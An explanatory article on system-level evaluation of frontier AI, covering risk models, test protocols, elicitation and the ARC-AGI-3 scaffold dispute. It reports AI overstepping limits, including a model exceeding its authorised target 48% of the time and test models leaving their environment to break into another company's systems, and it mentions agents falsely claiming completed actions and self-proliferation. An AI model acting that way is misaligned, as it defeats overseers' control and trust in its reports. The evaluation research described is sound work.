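# System-level evaluation of frontier AI: defining, testing and judging catastrophic and societal risk

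## What it means to evaluate a system rather than a model

System-level evaluation tests an AI system in the setting where people use it, together with its tools, its safeguards and, where they matter to the risk, the people and institutions it affects. It grew out of an older practice in which researchers gave an AI model a fixed set of questions and counted the right answers. Developers, government institutes and independent testers now evaluate systems to find out whether they could cause serious harm. Much of this work concerns frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models and the products companies build on them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, on which more than 100 independent experts advised, describes a dilemma that makes such testing attractive to governments. If they act early, they may lock in ineffective measures, but if they wait for conclusive evidence,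 they may leave society exposed.

### Model, system and benchmark

An AI model is a trained network that turns an input into an output. An AI system is the model as someone uses it, together with its prompts, tools, memory, safeguards and permissions.

The same model can cause different harms depending on the system built around it. For example, a shop's website chatbot might start as a model with standing instructions about tone and company policy. The shop then adds search, so the answers also depend on order records and web pages, and text written by strangers can reach the model. Next it adds tools, small programs that issue a refund or change a delivery address, with a member of staff approving each use. Finally it drops the approval step, and the chatbot becomes an agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision. *How should evaluators test AI systems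 (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), describes how one fault changes across a similar series of systems. In a general-purpose model the fault is a made-up historical fact, and in a customer-service chatbot it is a made-up refund policy. In an agent it may be a wrong refund that is issued, or a claim to have done something that never happened.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which makes results easy to compare. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *Safety by Measurement*, give the example of MNIST, a 1998 collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, all centred and the same size, with different writers for training and testing. When one team reported 95% and another 98%, everyone knew what the numbers meant. But a benchmark that tests the bare model would give the shop the same score at all four stages. Xia, Zhu and colleagues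 (2024), in *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety*, use the example of a self-parking car. A good result for its object-recognition model does not make the car safe, since the car also has to steer precisely and avoid obstacles.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) favour testing the whole system because developers often do not disclose how the parts of a new system work, and the parts may be hard to separate. They concede that the ability credited to a model then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. Results for one system also generalise poorly to others. The shop's refund tests provide little evidence of how the same model would perform in a hospital, and a developer who releases a model to thousands of businesses cannot test every system they will build. Model tests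 are therefore still useful as a first look at what any of those systems might be able to do.

### Five things an evaluator can measure

People often speak of "how dangerous" a system is as though that were one quantity. It helps to pull five apart.

| Object of measurement | Question | For the shop's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What can the system do when someone tries hard to make it do it? | Could an expert get it to find a security flaw in the payment software? |
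| Propensity | What does it tend to do without being pushed? | Does it report a refund as paid when the payment failed? |
| Safeguards | How well do refusals, filters, limits and account bans hold, including under attack? | Does the refund limit hold against a customer who lies? |
| Exposure | Who uses it, how often, for what, and with what access? | How many customers use it, and does anyone check the refunds? |
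| Impact | What changes in the world as a result? | How much money goes to fraudsters, and do honest customers fare better or worse? |

Grey and Segerie stress that a test can prove that a capability is present but never that it is absent, because a better attempt might have brought it out. Propensity is harder to see in a final score. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, imagine two negotiators who win the same discount for a client and so would get the same score for it, though one finds shared interests and the other uses threats.

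Grey and Segerie list capability, propensity and control, where control means whether safety measures hold when the model itself works against them. Safeguards is a broader category that also covers human attackers, who are the more likely problem for the shop. Exposure and impact are not properties of the model. Exposure can grow a thousandfold after release without any change to the code, which is one reason a system that passed its tests in January may need to be evaluated again in June.

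### Two kinds of risk, two kinds of test

Catastrophic risk is the risk of sudden, very large harm, such as mass casualties, the loss of critical infrastructure or loss of control over AI. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gives a rough scale of tens of thousands of deaths, or economic or environmental damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Societal risk is the risk of harm that spreads over many people or institutions and often builds gradually, such as a loss of trust in news media or the decline of an occupation.

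A single user may be enough to cause a catastrophe, and evaluators cannot wait to count cases. They therefore push the system as hard as they can to see whether it can complete the steps that the harm would require. Shevlane and colleagues propose a deliberately severe rule, which treats a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it applies them harmfully on its own. The rule gives little weight to what the typical user does with the model.

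Societal risk depends mostly on how the system affects typical users. Suppose (the figures are invented) that long use of a chatbot leaves one user in a thousand seriously worse off. A trial with 500 people would have about a 60% chance of finding no such case, yet among 100 million users there would be 100,000. This could happen even if no single answer looked wrong. To detect such an effect, researchers would need to follow many users over a long period and estimate how they would have fared without the chatbot, because pushing the system to its limits would not reveal it.

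Shevlane and colleagues left out "structural" risks, those that depend especially on social, political and economic forces, because testing a model reveals less about them. But their definition of extreme harm overlaps with these risks. It includes a serious decline in public discourse and the widespread disempowerment of publics and governments, either of which could happen slowly. Regulators have run into the same overlap. According to a summary by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers always to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber capability; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation could mean one devastating campaign or a small daily influence on millions of people, and a test designed for one would be poor at detecting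 the other.

### The three layers

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) offers a widely useful way to classify evaluations, based on what the evaluator looks at.

The capability layer covers the technical side of the system (its outputs, training data and filters). This layer is wider than "capability" in the table above because it also includes tests of propensity, such as a check for stereotyped images. The human interaction layer covers what happens to people who use the system, and its tests need human participants. The systemic impact layer covers the institutions, economies and natural environments in which many people use the system.

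The idea behind the map is older than generative AI. Safety engineers once assessed a plant by listing how each part could fail and adding up the results. That method works for hazardous materials in a closed process, but not where software and people interact freely, because their interactions can cause accidents even when every part works as intended.

Misinformation is the paper's worked example. At the capability layer, evaluators can count how often a system states something false. Whether anyone believes the false statement depends on who reads it, in what setting, and whether the product labels its output clearly. Whether the public ends up worse informed depends on further factors, such as whether there are fact-checkers and institutions people trust. Error counts can therefore overstate or understate harm. A system with many errors may do little harm if its readers check what it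 says, and one with very few could do more if its record persuades people to stop checking.

The same holds for biological risk. Weidinger and colleagues propose testing it at three layers: whether a model can output harmful biological information, how much difficulty a person has in trying to use it, and how a resulting hazard might spread. Testing the model alone can overstate the risk, because a person with no training may be unable to use the information, or understate it, because a user may find a missing step elsewhere.

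Some effects at this layer have no counterpart at the lower ones. If millions of people draft their essays with the same few models, writing may grow more uniform, even if each essay is fine on its own. Evidence before release is weakest at this layer, so evaluators rely on forecasts, pilot studies and comparisons with earlier technologies. Evaluators can work on all the layers at once, but most of the evaluations that Weidinger and colleagues found in their survey, which ran to October 2023, were at the capability layer, and about three-quarters tested text output.

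### How the shift came about

"Model evaluation for extreme risks", a 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and non-profits, set much of the agenda for evaluating catastrophic risk. It called for developers to test whether a model has dangerous capabilities and whether it would tend to use them harmfully. It listed nine such capabilities, from cyber-offence to self-proliferation, the ability of a model to spread and sustain copies of itself. ARC Evals, a non-profit testing team, had already tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. Although its title refers only to models, the paper recommended testing with and without external tools and output filters. The first limitation it listed was that tests can miss factors outside the AI system, such as tools that appear only after the test.

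A year later, Xia and colleagues addressed the problem that AI researchers, software engineers and governance specialists were using "evaluation", "testing" and "assessment" for different activities. They proposed definitions in which evaluating a system, unlike evaluating a model, includes assessing risk and wider, longer-term impact. They also wanted evaluators to examine safeguards as separate components and check whether the safeguards still work when the setting changes.

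Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that the field needs to mature, using other industries as a model. Car safety first focused on drivers' faults, then on how well a car protects its occupants in a crash, and later on pedestrians and cyclists as well. Medicine relies on reports after release as well as trials before it. An incident database helped to reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, and a changed dosage recommendation for young males followed. They report that fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations up to December 2023 considered how people interact with the system, and fewer than 10% considered the broader context. They acknowledge that the comparison with other industries has limits. A drug has a stated purpose, while a general-purpose chatbot has no specific purpose and may answer the same question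 differently at different times.

### What was different by 2026

Two developments turned these arguments into daily practice. One was that models began to work as agents. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes the change as a move from checking whether an output is correct to checking whether a system behaved correctly over time, under uncertainty and within its constraints. A final score can hide much of that behaviour. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) observes that two agents may both finish a task yet differ widely in retries, failed edits and calls for human help; the score also does not show whether a gain came from a better model or from better software around it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) adds a level above the single agent, where several agents work with human operators inside an organisation.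 Some effects appear only at that level, which casts doubt on any safety claim based on tests of the parts.

The other development was saturation, with the best models' scores converging near the top of the scale on many benchmarks. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured saturation on 60 language benchmarks. It divides the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the statistical noise expected in that gap, calls the result R, and computes an index, exp(−R²), that approaches 1 when the leading models are indistinguishable. On a benchmark of 10,000 questions, best and fifth-best scores of 92% and 90% give an index of 0.78, while scores of 92% and 82% give about 0.01. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly or very highly saturated.

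That count depends heavily on how benchmark size is measured. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions, so that 10,000 questions count as 100, to keep huge benchmarks from dominating. With the full number, the benchmark that scored 0.78 would score almost zero. When they tested the full number, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed, but fewer than one in five stayed in the same category. The ranking is therefore more robust than the count. Saturation may also mean that models have mastered the task, so it is not in itself a fault.

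Developers have moved on from older benchmarks. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU (a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects) or MATH-500, though it notes that a company may leave out a result for reasons other than saturation. Rules have been slower to shift from models to systems. The European code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) adopts a principle of assessing risk in context, but it applies to providers of the most far-reaching models and not to AI systems.

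### The order of work

Weidinger and colleagues divide an evaluation into four steps: choose a target, turn it into something observable, measure it, and judge the result. Singapore AISI describes the practical work between these steps.

A shop might worry that its AI agent will pay fraudsters. It can measure this risk as the share of staged fraudulent requests that end in a payment. The evaluators then specify the exact system they are testing, with the same tools, filters, memory and permissions as the live one, because changing any of these can change the score. They isolate the test so that no real money leaves the shop, then run it with both honest and dishonest customers and read the logs to see how the agent reached each result.

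Once a test produces a number, the evaluators have to check whether it measures the harm they were worried about, because staged fraud may be cruder than real fraud. Only then can they judge the result, either against failures the shop will not accept however rare they are, or against a comparison such as the record of its human staff. The same order applies when the harm is a pandemic or a crippled power grid, and when evaluators are assessing a whole company that runs its own unreleased models.

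Evaluation continues after release, because use reveals faults that no one thought to test for. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of AI-written code that runs correctly but that users often misunderstand and misapply. A developer who learns this from monitoring can add a test of how readable the code is and run it on the next system before release.

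## From a feared harm to a measurable quantity

A shop can test how its AI agent handles fraud by staging a fraud attempt, but evaluators can't stage a pandemic or a month without electricity, so they have to work back from the harm they fear to something they can test. They do this with a risk model, which sets out each step from an AI system to a harm, with a probability or size for each step where possible. Without a risk model, a developer may learn that an AI model solves 60% of a set of hacking puzzles and still not know whether more hospitals will lose their records to criminals.

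### Building the chain

The first task is to specify the harm, who would cause it and how. For example, "a criminal group breaks into small firms, locks their files and demands a ransom" is specific enough to estimate how often it happens and what it costs, while "cyberattack" is too vague.

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington think tank, lists six things worth measuring:

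1. the harmful outcome, and the point at which it becomes feasible
2. the actor, and what that actor already has
3. the bottleneck, meaning the stage that holds the actor back, and how far the AI eases it
4. what the actor gains, such as a faster, larger, more reliable or better hidden attack, or one that takes less skill
5. what people must still do themselves, and which physical obstacles are left
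6. whether the same capability also helps defenders

The guide pictures the actor on a ladder below a gate, which marks the point at which the harm becomes feasible. The gate's height represents how hard that point is to reach, not how bad the outcome would be. The rungs are money, skill, equipment and access. AI may add some, but their value depends on the rungs already there. For example, an explanation of uranium enrichment brings someone without centrifuges no closer to a bomb, but it could help a state with a civilian nuclear industry, which may lack only the expertise.

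The next step is to break the route into stages. A ransomware group has to get into a network, take control of more of it, and lock the files and backups. If every stage is necessary, the chance that the attack succeeds is the product of the chances at each stage, given success at the one before. With invented chances of 10%, 50% and 40%, the attack has a 2% chance of succeeding. The bottleneck is getting in. If AI raised the chance of that by ten percentage points, to 20%, successful attacks would double. The same ten-point rise at the second stage would increase them by only a fifth.

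In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out that narrow stages are easier to match with tests, but a long list of stages leaves out routes a real attacker might take. Experts may also imagine different routes when they estimate each stage, so that the combined figure describes no attack that could happen.

Evaluators then ask what the AI changes at the bottleneck, compared with the actor's other means. The most direct evidence comes from trials in which people attempt a task with and without AI, but these trials are expensive and their results apply only to the model tested. So evaluators often use a proxy, a cheaper test whose result stands in for the change they care about.

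Finally, they set a threshold before anyone sees the results. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) places this decision in the planning stage, before any analysis. A developer who chooses the threshold afterwards can choose one that the model already meets. Most developers' thresholds are levels of capability, but Murray and colleagues want to express them as levels of risk, as aviation does. Under US guidance, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. Even for a capability threshold, developers need a risk model to explain why that level of capability is dangerous.

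### Multiplying the factors

The basic formula is short:

**expected harm per year = number of attempts × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success**

The table applies it to ransomware attacks on small firms in one country. All the numbers are invented, and each could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

| Factor | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
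| Probability of success | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Harm per success | $250,000 | $500,000 | $1 million |
| Expected harm per year | $1.25 million | $10 million | $80 million |

Each factor is only modestly uncertain, but the highest result is 64 times the lowest. If the errors are independent, they will rarely all point the same way. If each range also has a 90% chance of containing the true value, with errors upwards and downwards equally likely, the 90% range for the product runs from about $3 million to $33 million. The product's average is about $13 million, above the best guess, because doubling a number adds more than halving it takes away. If the errors share a cause, such as an underestimate of how good the AI is, the range widens towards the full 64-fold spread.

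The effects of AI multiply in the same way. A system that raised each factor by 50% would more than triple the expected harm, from $10 million to about $34 million, even though no single change looks dramatic.

### From a benchmark score to a probability

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The paper comes from SaferAI, which specialises in managing AI risk.

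They first estimated each risk without useful help from AI. For ransomware against small firms, they assumed 10 criminal groups that each make 200 attacks a year, with a 6.4% chance of success and a cost of about $0.8 million per success. That gives 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year. The cost per success consists of $650,000 for recovery and an average ransom of $165,000, assuming 30% of victims pay $550,000 each. As a check, they scaled up the ransoms to cover everyone who carries out such attacks. The total was about $600 million a year, reasonably close to an outside estimate of $813 million for 2024.

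To add AI to the model, they needed proxies, so they looked at two dozen cyber benchmarks and kept two, Cybench and BountyBench. They wanted tests that leading models had not yet mastered, that other researchers trusted, and whose tasks resembled the stages of an attack. They also wanted fixed scoring and substantial tasks that they could rank by difficulty, which ruled out the many multiple-choice tests. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

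The benchmarks were a poor fit in places. Neither tests social engineering, tricking people into giving access. The team used Cybench for the outcome of ransom negotiations, reasoning that its cryptography puzzles give some idea of how securely an attacker could lock the files.

No data connect a score on either benchmark with the success of real attacks, so the team asked experts. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. A typical question was how likely a criminal group with full access to an AI is to complete a particular stage of an attack if a particular task is the hardest that the AI can reliably solve. For each factor, at five levels of difficulty, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. One scenario required 50 such sets of answers from each expert. The experts then discussed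 their answers and estimated again. This procedure, the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), is a version of the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing one another's reasons.

A Bayesian network combines the answers. It is a diagram of quantities joined by arrows, in which the probability of each quantity depends on those with arrows leading into it. Here the benchmark score, B, feeds into every stage of the attack. If sᵢ stands for success at stage i, then

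P(success | B) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B)

If either of two independent methods is enough to complete a stage, and their chances of success are p and q, the chance of completing the stage is p + q − pq, so 30% and 20% give 44%. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, calculates the yearly loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. Because each run uses only one expert, a pessimist's high figures are combined with each other, and the final range reflects errors that the factors share.

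The human experts covered only one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, the team asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five imaginary specialists. On the scenario the experts had covered, the model's probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. As a result, the experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the model's.

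With AI at the level of October 2025, the estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose further for a hypothetical AI that could complete every task on both benchmarks. No single factor drove the increases. The risk fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large firms, partly because the language model predicted that mediocre AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues also attribute the decreases to a flaw in the method, because the language model often gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which cut off the high values and lowered the average.

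For ransomware against small firms, the language model's answers implied a yearly loss of $9 million to $1.75 billion (5th to 95th percentile). The team advises against basing decisions on the exact figures and considers comparisons between scenarios more useful. But even the comparisons need care, because the largest increase was for phishing by amateurs, which depends on deceiving people, and neither benchmark tests that skill. Models have also become much more capable since October 2025, so the order of the scenarios may have changed.

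### Probabilistic risk assessment

Long before AI developers did, nuclear engineers had to estimate the chance of disasters that had rarely or never happened. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces their method, probabilistic risk assessment, to a 1975 study of reactor safety that made the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts from an accident, such as damage to the reactor core, and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from one event, such as a loss of coolant, and branches forward at each safety system that might work or fail. Engineers can then use the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves to calculate how often a reactor will fail.

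Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain that nobody can divide a neural network, unlike a system of pumps and valves, into small parts with known failure rates, and that an AI system may fail by a route that no one drew on the tree. They compare the problem to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

Their adaptation changes how assessors find hazards and estimate their size. To find hazards, assessors work through a taxonomy of the system's capabilities, its knowledge, what its tools and access allow it to do, and the parts of society it could affect. This should reveal hazards that a list of familiar concerns would miss. Assessors consider both competence and incompetence, since a system could cause harm by being good at persuasion or bad at medicine. They also trace each route from the system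 to the harm and back.

Assessors can estimate the size of a hazard using broad bands, each spanning roughly a factor of ten, and write down the assumptions behind each choice. They can then put a scenario between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 a year without having to defend a figure of 0.04%. A band is more honest than a precise figure when data are scarce, but it makes progress harder to see, because a safeguard that halves a risk may leave it in the same band.

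The European code of practice calls for developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, report that there is no consensus on what that is.

### Objections and replies

Most of these estimates lack base rates, which are records of how often similar events have happened. Criminals seldom disclose failed attacks and victims often hide their losses, so sources differ widely even on ransomware. For an attack that has never happened, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it by any factor still gives zero. Defenders of risk modelling reply that other industries manage without full records. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier SaferAI pilot, gives the example of the US nuclear regulator, which uses expert judgement to estimate the risks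 of power plants.

Murray and colleagues add that a numerical forecast can be proved wrong. If a risk model predicts ten times more damage and none appears, its builders have to revise it, whereas a warning that damage will rise "significantly" is consistent with almost any outcome. This is a good argument for cybercrime, where new data arrive every year, although they concede that AI and criminal habits are changing at the same time, so a rise in attacks would be hard to attribute to a given level of AI. The argument is much weaker for engineered pandemics, because it would take a disaster to test the forecast.

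A second difficulty is that experts disagree, and some are careless. In the ransomware study, one expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the baseline for attackers without it. Another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty. SaferAI replies that using numbers lets people see where they disagree. Two experts who both call a risk "serious" may have figures in mind that differ a hundredfold, and they will discover this only by writing the figures down. Modellers can then work out which disagreement affects the total most and spend money on a test that would narrow it.

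There is some evidence that expert review catches mistakes. The SaferAI team secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities it sent to one reviewer, who challenged all three. But the test involved only one reviewer, and spotting a planted error is easier than estimating the right probability.

A risk model also leaves out whatever its builders did not think of. Murray and colleagues counted 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and method in cybercrime and modelled nine. They favoured kinds of attack that had happened before, and judged that novel ones, such as those launched by an AI agent, would probably be a small part of the risk over the following year. Seven months later, according to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had left their test environment and broken into another company's systems. The judgement may still be right if risk is measured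 in money, since ordinary cybercrime is so costly, but none of the nine scenarios had an AI system as the attacker. A wider search for hazards, like the one Wisakanto and colleagues propose, would help, as would a margin of safety for hazards the search misses, though neither can show that every hazard has been found.

Expected harm can also obscure the disasters that evaluators care about most. A certain loss of $10 million a year and a one-in-10,000 annual chance of losing $100 billion have the same expected value, but a government would prepare for them very differently. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates such extreme losses and recommend modelling them separately. The probability that losses exceed a given amount may also be more useful to decision-makers than the average.

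### Why societal harms resist the formula

All these methods work best when there is an attacker, or at least an event that starts the chain. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for diffuse harms such as labour market disruption, and Jackson and colleagues left job losses and biased algorithms out of their study.

The formula is hard to apply to a fear such as AI closing off entry-level work in law. Thousands of firms each hire slightly fewer trainees, for many reasons, including interest rates, pressure from clients and older software. Some causes reinforce each other, since firms come to depend more on AI as fewer people learn the work. The formula's first two factors have no clear meaning here, because there are no attempts to count and no moment at which the process succeeds or fails. The third requires an estimate of how many trainees the firms would have hired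 without AI.

There is also no agreed level of acceptable harm. Aviation regulators can set a limit on crashes because nobody wants crashes. Cheaper legal advice, by contrast, helps clients but hurts trainees. Setting a threshold would mean deciding how much harm to trainees a given benefit to clients justifies, which is a political choice that better measurement will not settle.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, nevertheless put both kinds of risk on one scale. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if current practice continued. Five risks, including inequality and unemployment as well as the concentration of power, stayed above 10% even with pragmatic countermeasures.

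These figures depend on what counts as a catastrophe. The definition included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. Read literally, the first two thresholds equate a death with $100,000, far less than regulators in rich countries usually assume. Saeri and colleagues warn that the levels may not be equivalent and that the percentages summarise beliefs, not observed frequencies.

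The risks also overlap. Competition between developers tied for the highest severity score, but it does much of its harm by making other risks worse, for instance when a company rushes out an unsafe system. Even with countermeasures, the experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be above 70%, and probably few of the experts believed that. The survey is better evidence of which risks worry experts than of how large those risks are.

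### Measuring the society as well as the hazard

Another approach is to measure how vulnerable a society is to the harm. The same malicious software does less damage in a country where firms install security updates promptly and keep offline backups. These habits lower both the probability of success and the harm per success in the formula, but testing an AI system does not measure them.

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes three groups of indicators. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make a society easier to harm, such as heavy reliance on digital services or poor public health. Coping capacity covers the means of responding straight after a shock, such as emergency services, cybersecurity specialists and stocks of medicine. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures that reduce the danger, such as training, safer software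 design and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

They tried the framework on Australia with public data and found possible improvements in medical stockpiles, checks on purchases of chemical and biological materials, and government cybersecurity. They could not establish whether Australia was well prepared, because nobody has defined adequate preparation. Many of the sources were international rankings, and a country can rank highly even if no country is ready. Recent data were often hard to find. It is also unclear how to weigh the indicators against each other, such as how many specialists would make up for slow security updates. Some indicators are crude. For example, one suggested proxy for the supply of cybersecurity professionals is the number of people who use GitHub, a code-sharing website.

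So far the framework covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological attacks, and slower harms fit it imperfectly. Coping capacity concerns the immediate aftermath of a shock, which a gradual loss of entry-level jobs doesn't have. The other two groups are easier to apply to slower harms. Researchers could record how many people work in exposed occupations and how easily they can retrain, without first determining how many lost jobs were due to AI.

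## Fixing which system is tested

Once evaluators know what they want to measure, they have to write down exactly which system they will test. A language model on its own only assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of a text. To get an answer from it, a tester has to supply a prompt and a rule for choosing among those pieces, and most tests add much more. Every "model score" is therefore a score for a system built on the model, and another team can repeat the test only if it knows what that system was.

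### What a protocol records

| Item | What to record | How it could change the result for the shop's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact release | The provider may update a model without changing its name |
| System prompt | The standing instructions, word for word | "Resolve complaints quickly" may lead to more refunds |
| Scaffold | The software that lets the model plan, use tools and work over many steps | It may or may not let the agent check its work before paying |
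| Tools | Each tool, and how it responds, including when it fails | Without order records, the agent cannot spot a false claim |
| Memory | What carries over between steps and between conversations | A fraudster may build up trust over several chats |
| Sampling method | Randomness settings, number of attempts, rule for picking an answer | A fraudster who can try ten times needs only one success |
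| Computing budget | Limits on reasoning, steps, time and money | The agent may fail only because it ran out of steps |
| Safeguards | Which filters and limits are on | A filter may catch a request that the model would have granted |
| Interface | Website, app or developer interface, and type of account | The provider may run different filters on each |
| Permissions | What the agent may do without approval | An agent that can pay out $500 alone can lose more than one limited to $20 |

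The sampling method is easy to overlook. If an agent solves a task in 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The relevant figure depends on the user. Someone trying to break into a server can see which attempt worked and ignore the rest. A patient who asks about a dose gets one answer and may be unable to tell whether it is good.

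Whether safeguards are in place during a test can also change what the result means. OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether models exceed their instructions when a task is difficult or impossible. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time "without production safeguards". That figure measures the model's propensity, and customers would see this behaviour less often if the safeguards stop some of it.

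### The best of the systems tried

Developers rarely publish the score of the first system they try. They adjust the prompt, scaffold and sampling method, and report roughly the best result. Write m for the model, T for the set of systems the developer tried with it, and φ(s) for the score of system s. Then

**reported score of m ≈ the maximum of φ(s) over all s in T**

If three systems score 22%, 35% and 41%, the published score is 41%.

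The published score can be too low as a measure of what the model can do, because T, the set of systems tested, is a tiny part of the set that people could build. Adding a system to T can raise the maximum score but never lower it. The published score can also be too high, because the best of many noisy results is partly luck. Suppose a developer tests ten systems, each with a true success rate of 50%, and gives each its own random sample of 100 tasks. On average, the best of the ten will score about 58%. Running the winner again on fresh tasks corrects for the luck, but it doesn't show whether an untested system would have done better.

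Evaluators call the effort to bring out a model's full capability elicitation. If one developer tried 300 systems and another tried three, comparing their scores partly measures how much effort each put into elicitation.

### What attackers could reach and what users meet

Evaluators need the strongest configuration they can build to find out what an attacker could achieve, with the best scaffold, many attempts and a large computing budget. If they want to know what users encounter, they need to test the configuration as deployed, with ordinary settings and safeguards on, and focus more on typical results than on the best ones.

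A test of the shop's agent as deployed helps the shop estimate how much money it will lose to fraud. It gives little idea of whether someone could take the same model, add better tools, and find a flaw in the payment software. The shop's refund limit would not prevent this, because the attacker's system would not include it.

Evaluators also have to decide which attacker to test for. A paying customer can build any scaffold but still has to get past the provider's safeguards. A thief who copies the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, can remove many of the safeguards and train the model further. Testing with the safeguards on would therefore understate what the thief could do. If evaluators turned them off, the results would overstate what the customer could do, and evaluators would have to test the safeguards to learn by how much.

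### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by experiment. Scores depend on how many actions the player needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gives the model's results on two scaffolds. The standard scaffold gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted scaffold also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

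| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Adapted scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

OpenAI used the 99.9% in its announcement. That was the best of six results that differ by only about three points, so luck may have raised it slightly. The gap between the columns is far too large to be explained by luck. Surprisingly, the maximum effort setting was the cheapest to run on both scaffolds, so recording only the effort setting in a protocol does not establish the computing budget.

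The two columns grew out of a dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the model's poor results to the official scaffold. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI concluded that people comparing models should use the settings OpenAI uses in its own products. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard approach without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

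Both sides were right, but about different questions. The standard scaffold shows how models compare under equal, fairly minimal conditions, while the adapted one shows what a customer can get from a particular model. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and labels them. The adapted score is more useful for risk assessment because any customer can switch on the same two settings. A team that tested hacking skill with a scaffold that erased the model's reasoning at every step could badly underestimate the hacking ability available to criminals.

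The title of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the scaffold's contribution ("harness" is another word for scaffold). GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with similar settings, though on a different set of games, so much of the 99.9% must come from the newer model. But comparing 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8% would be just as misleading, because both the model and the scaffold differ. On the standard scaffold, the newer model scored 62.7%, up from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

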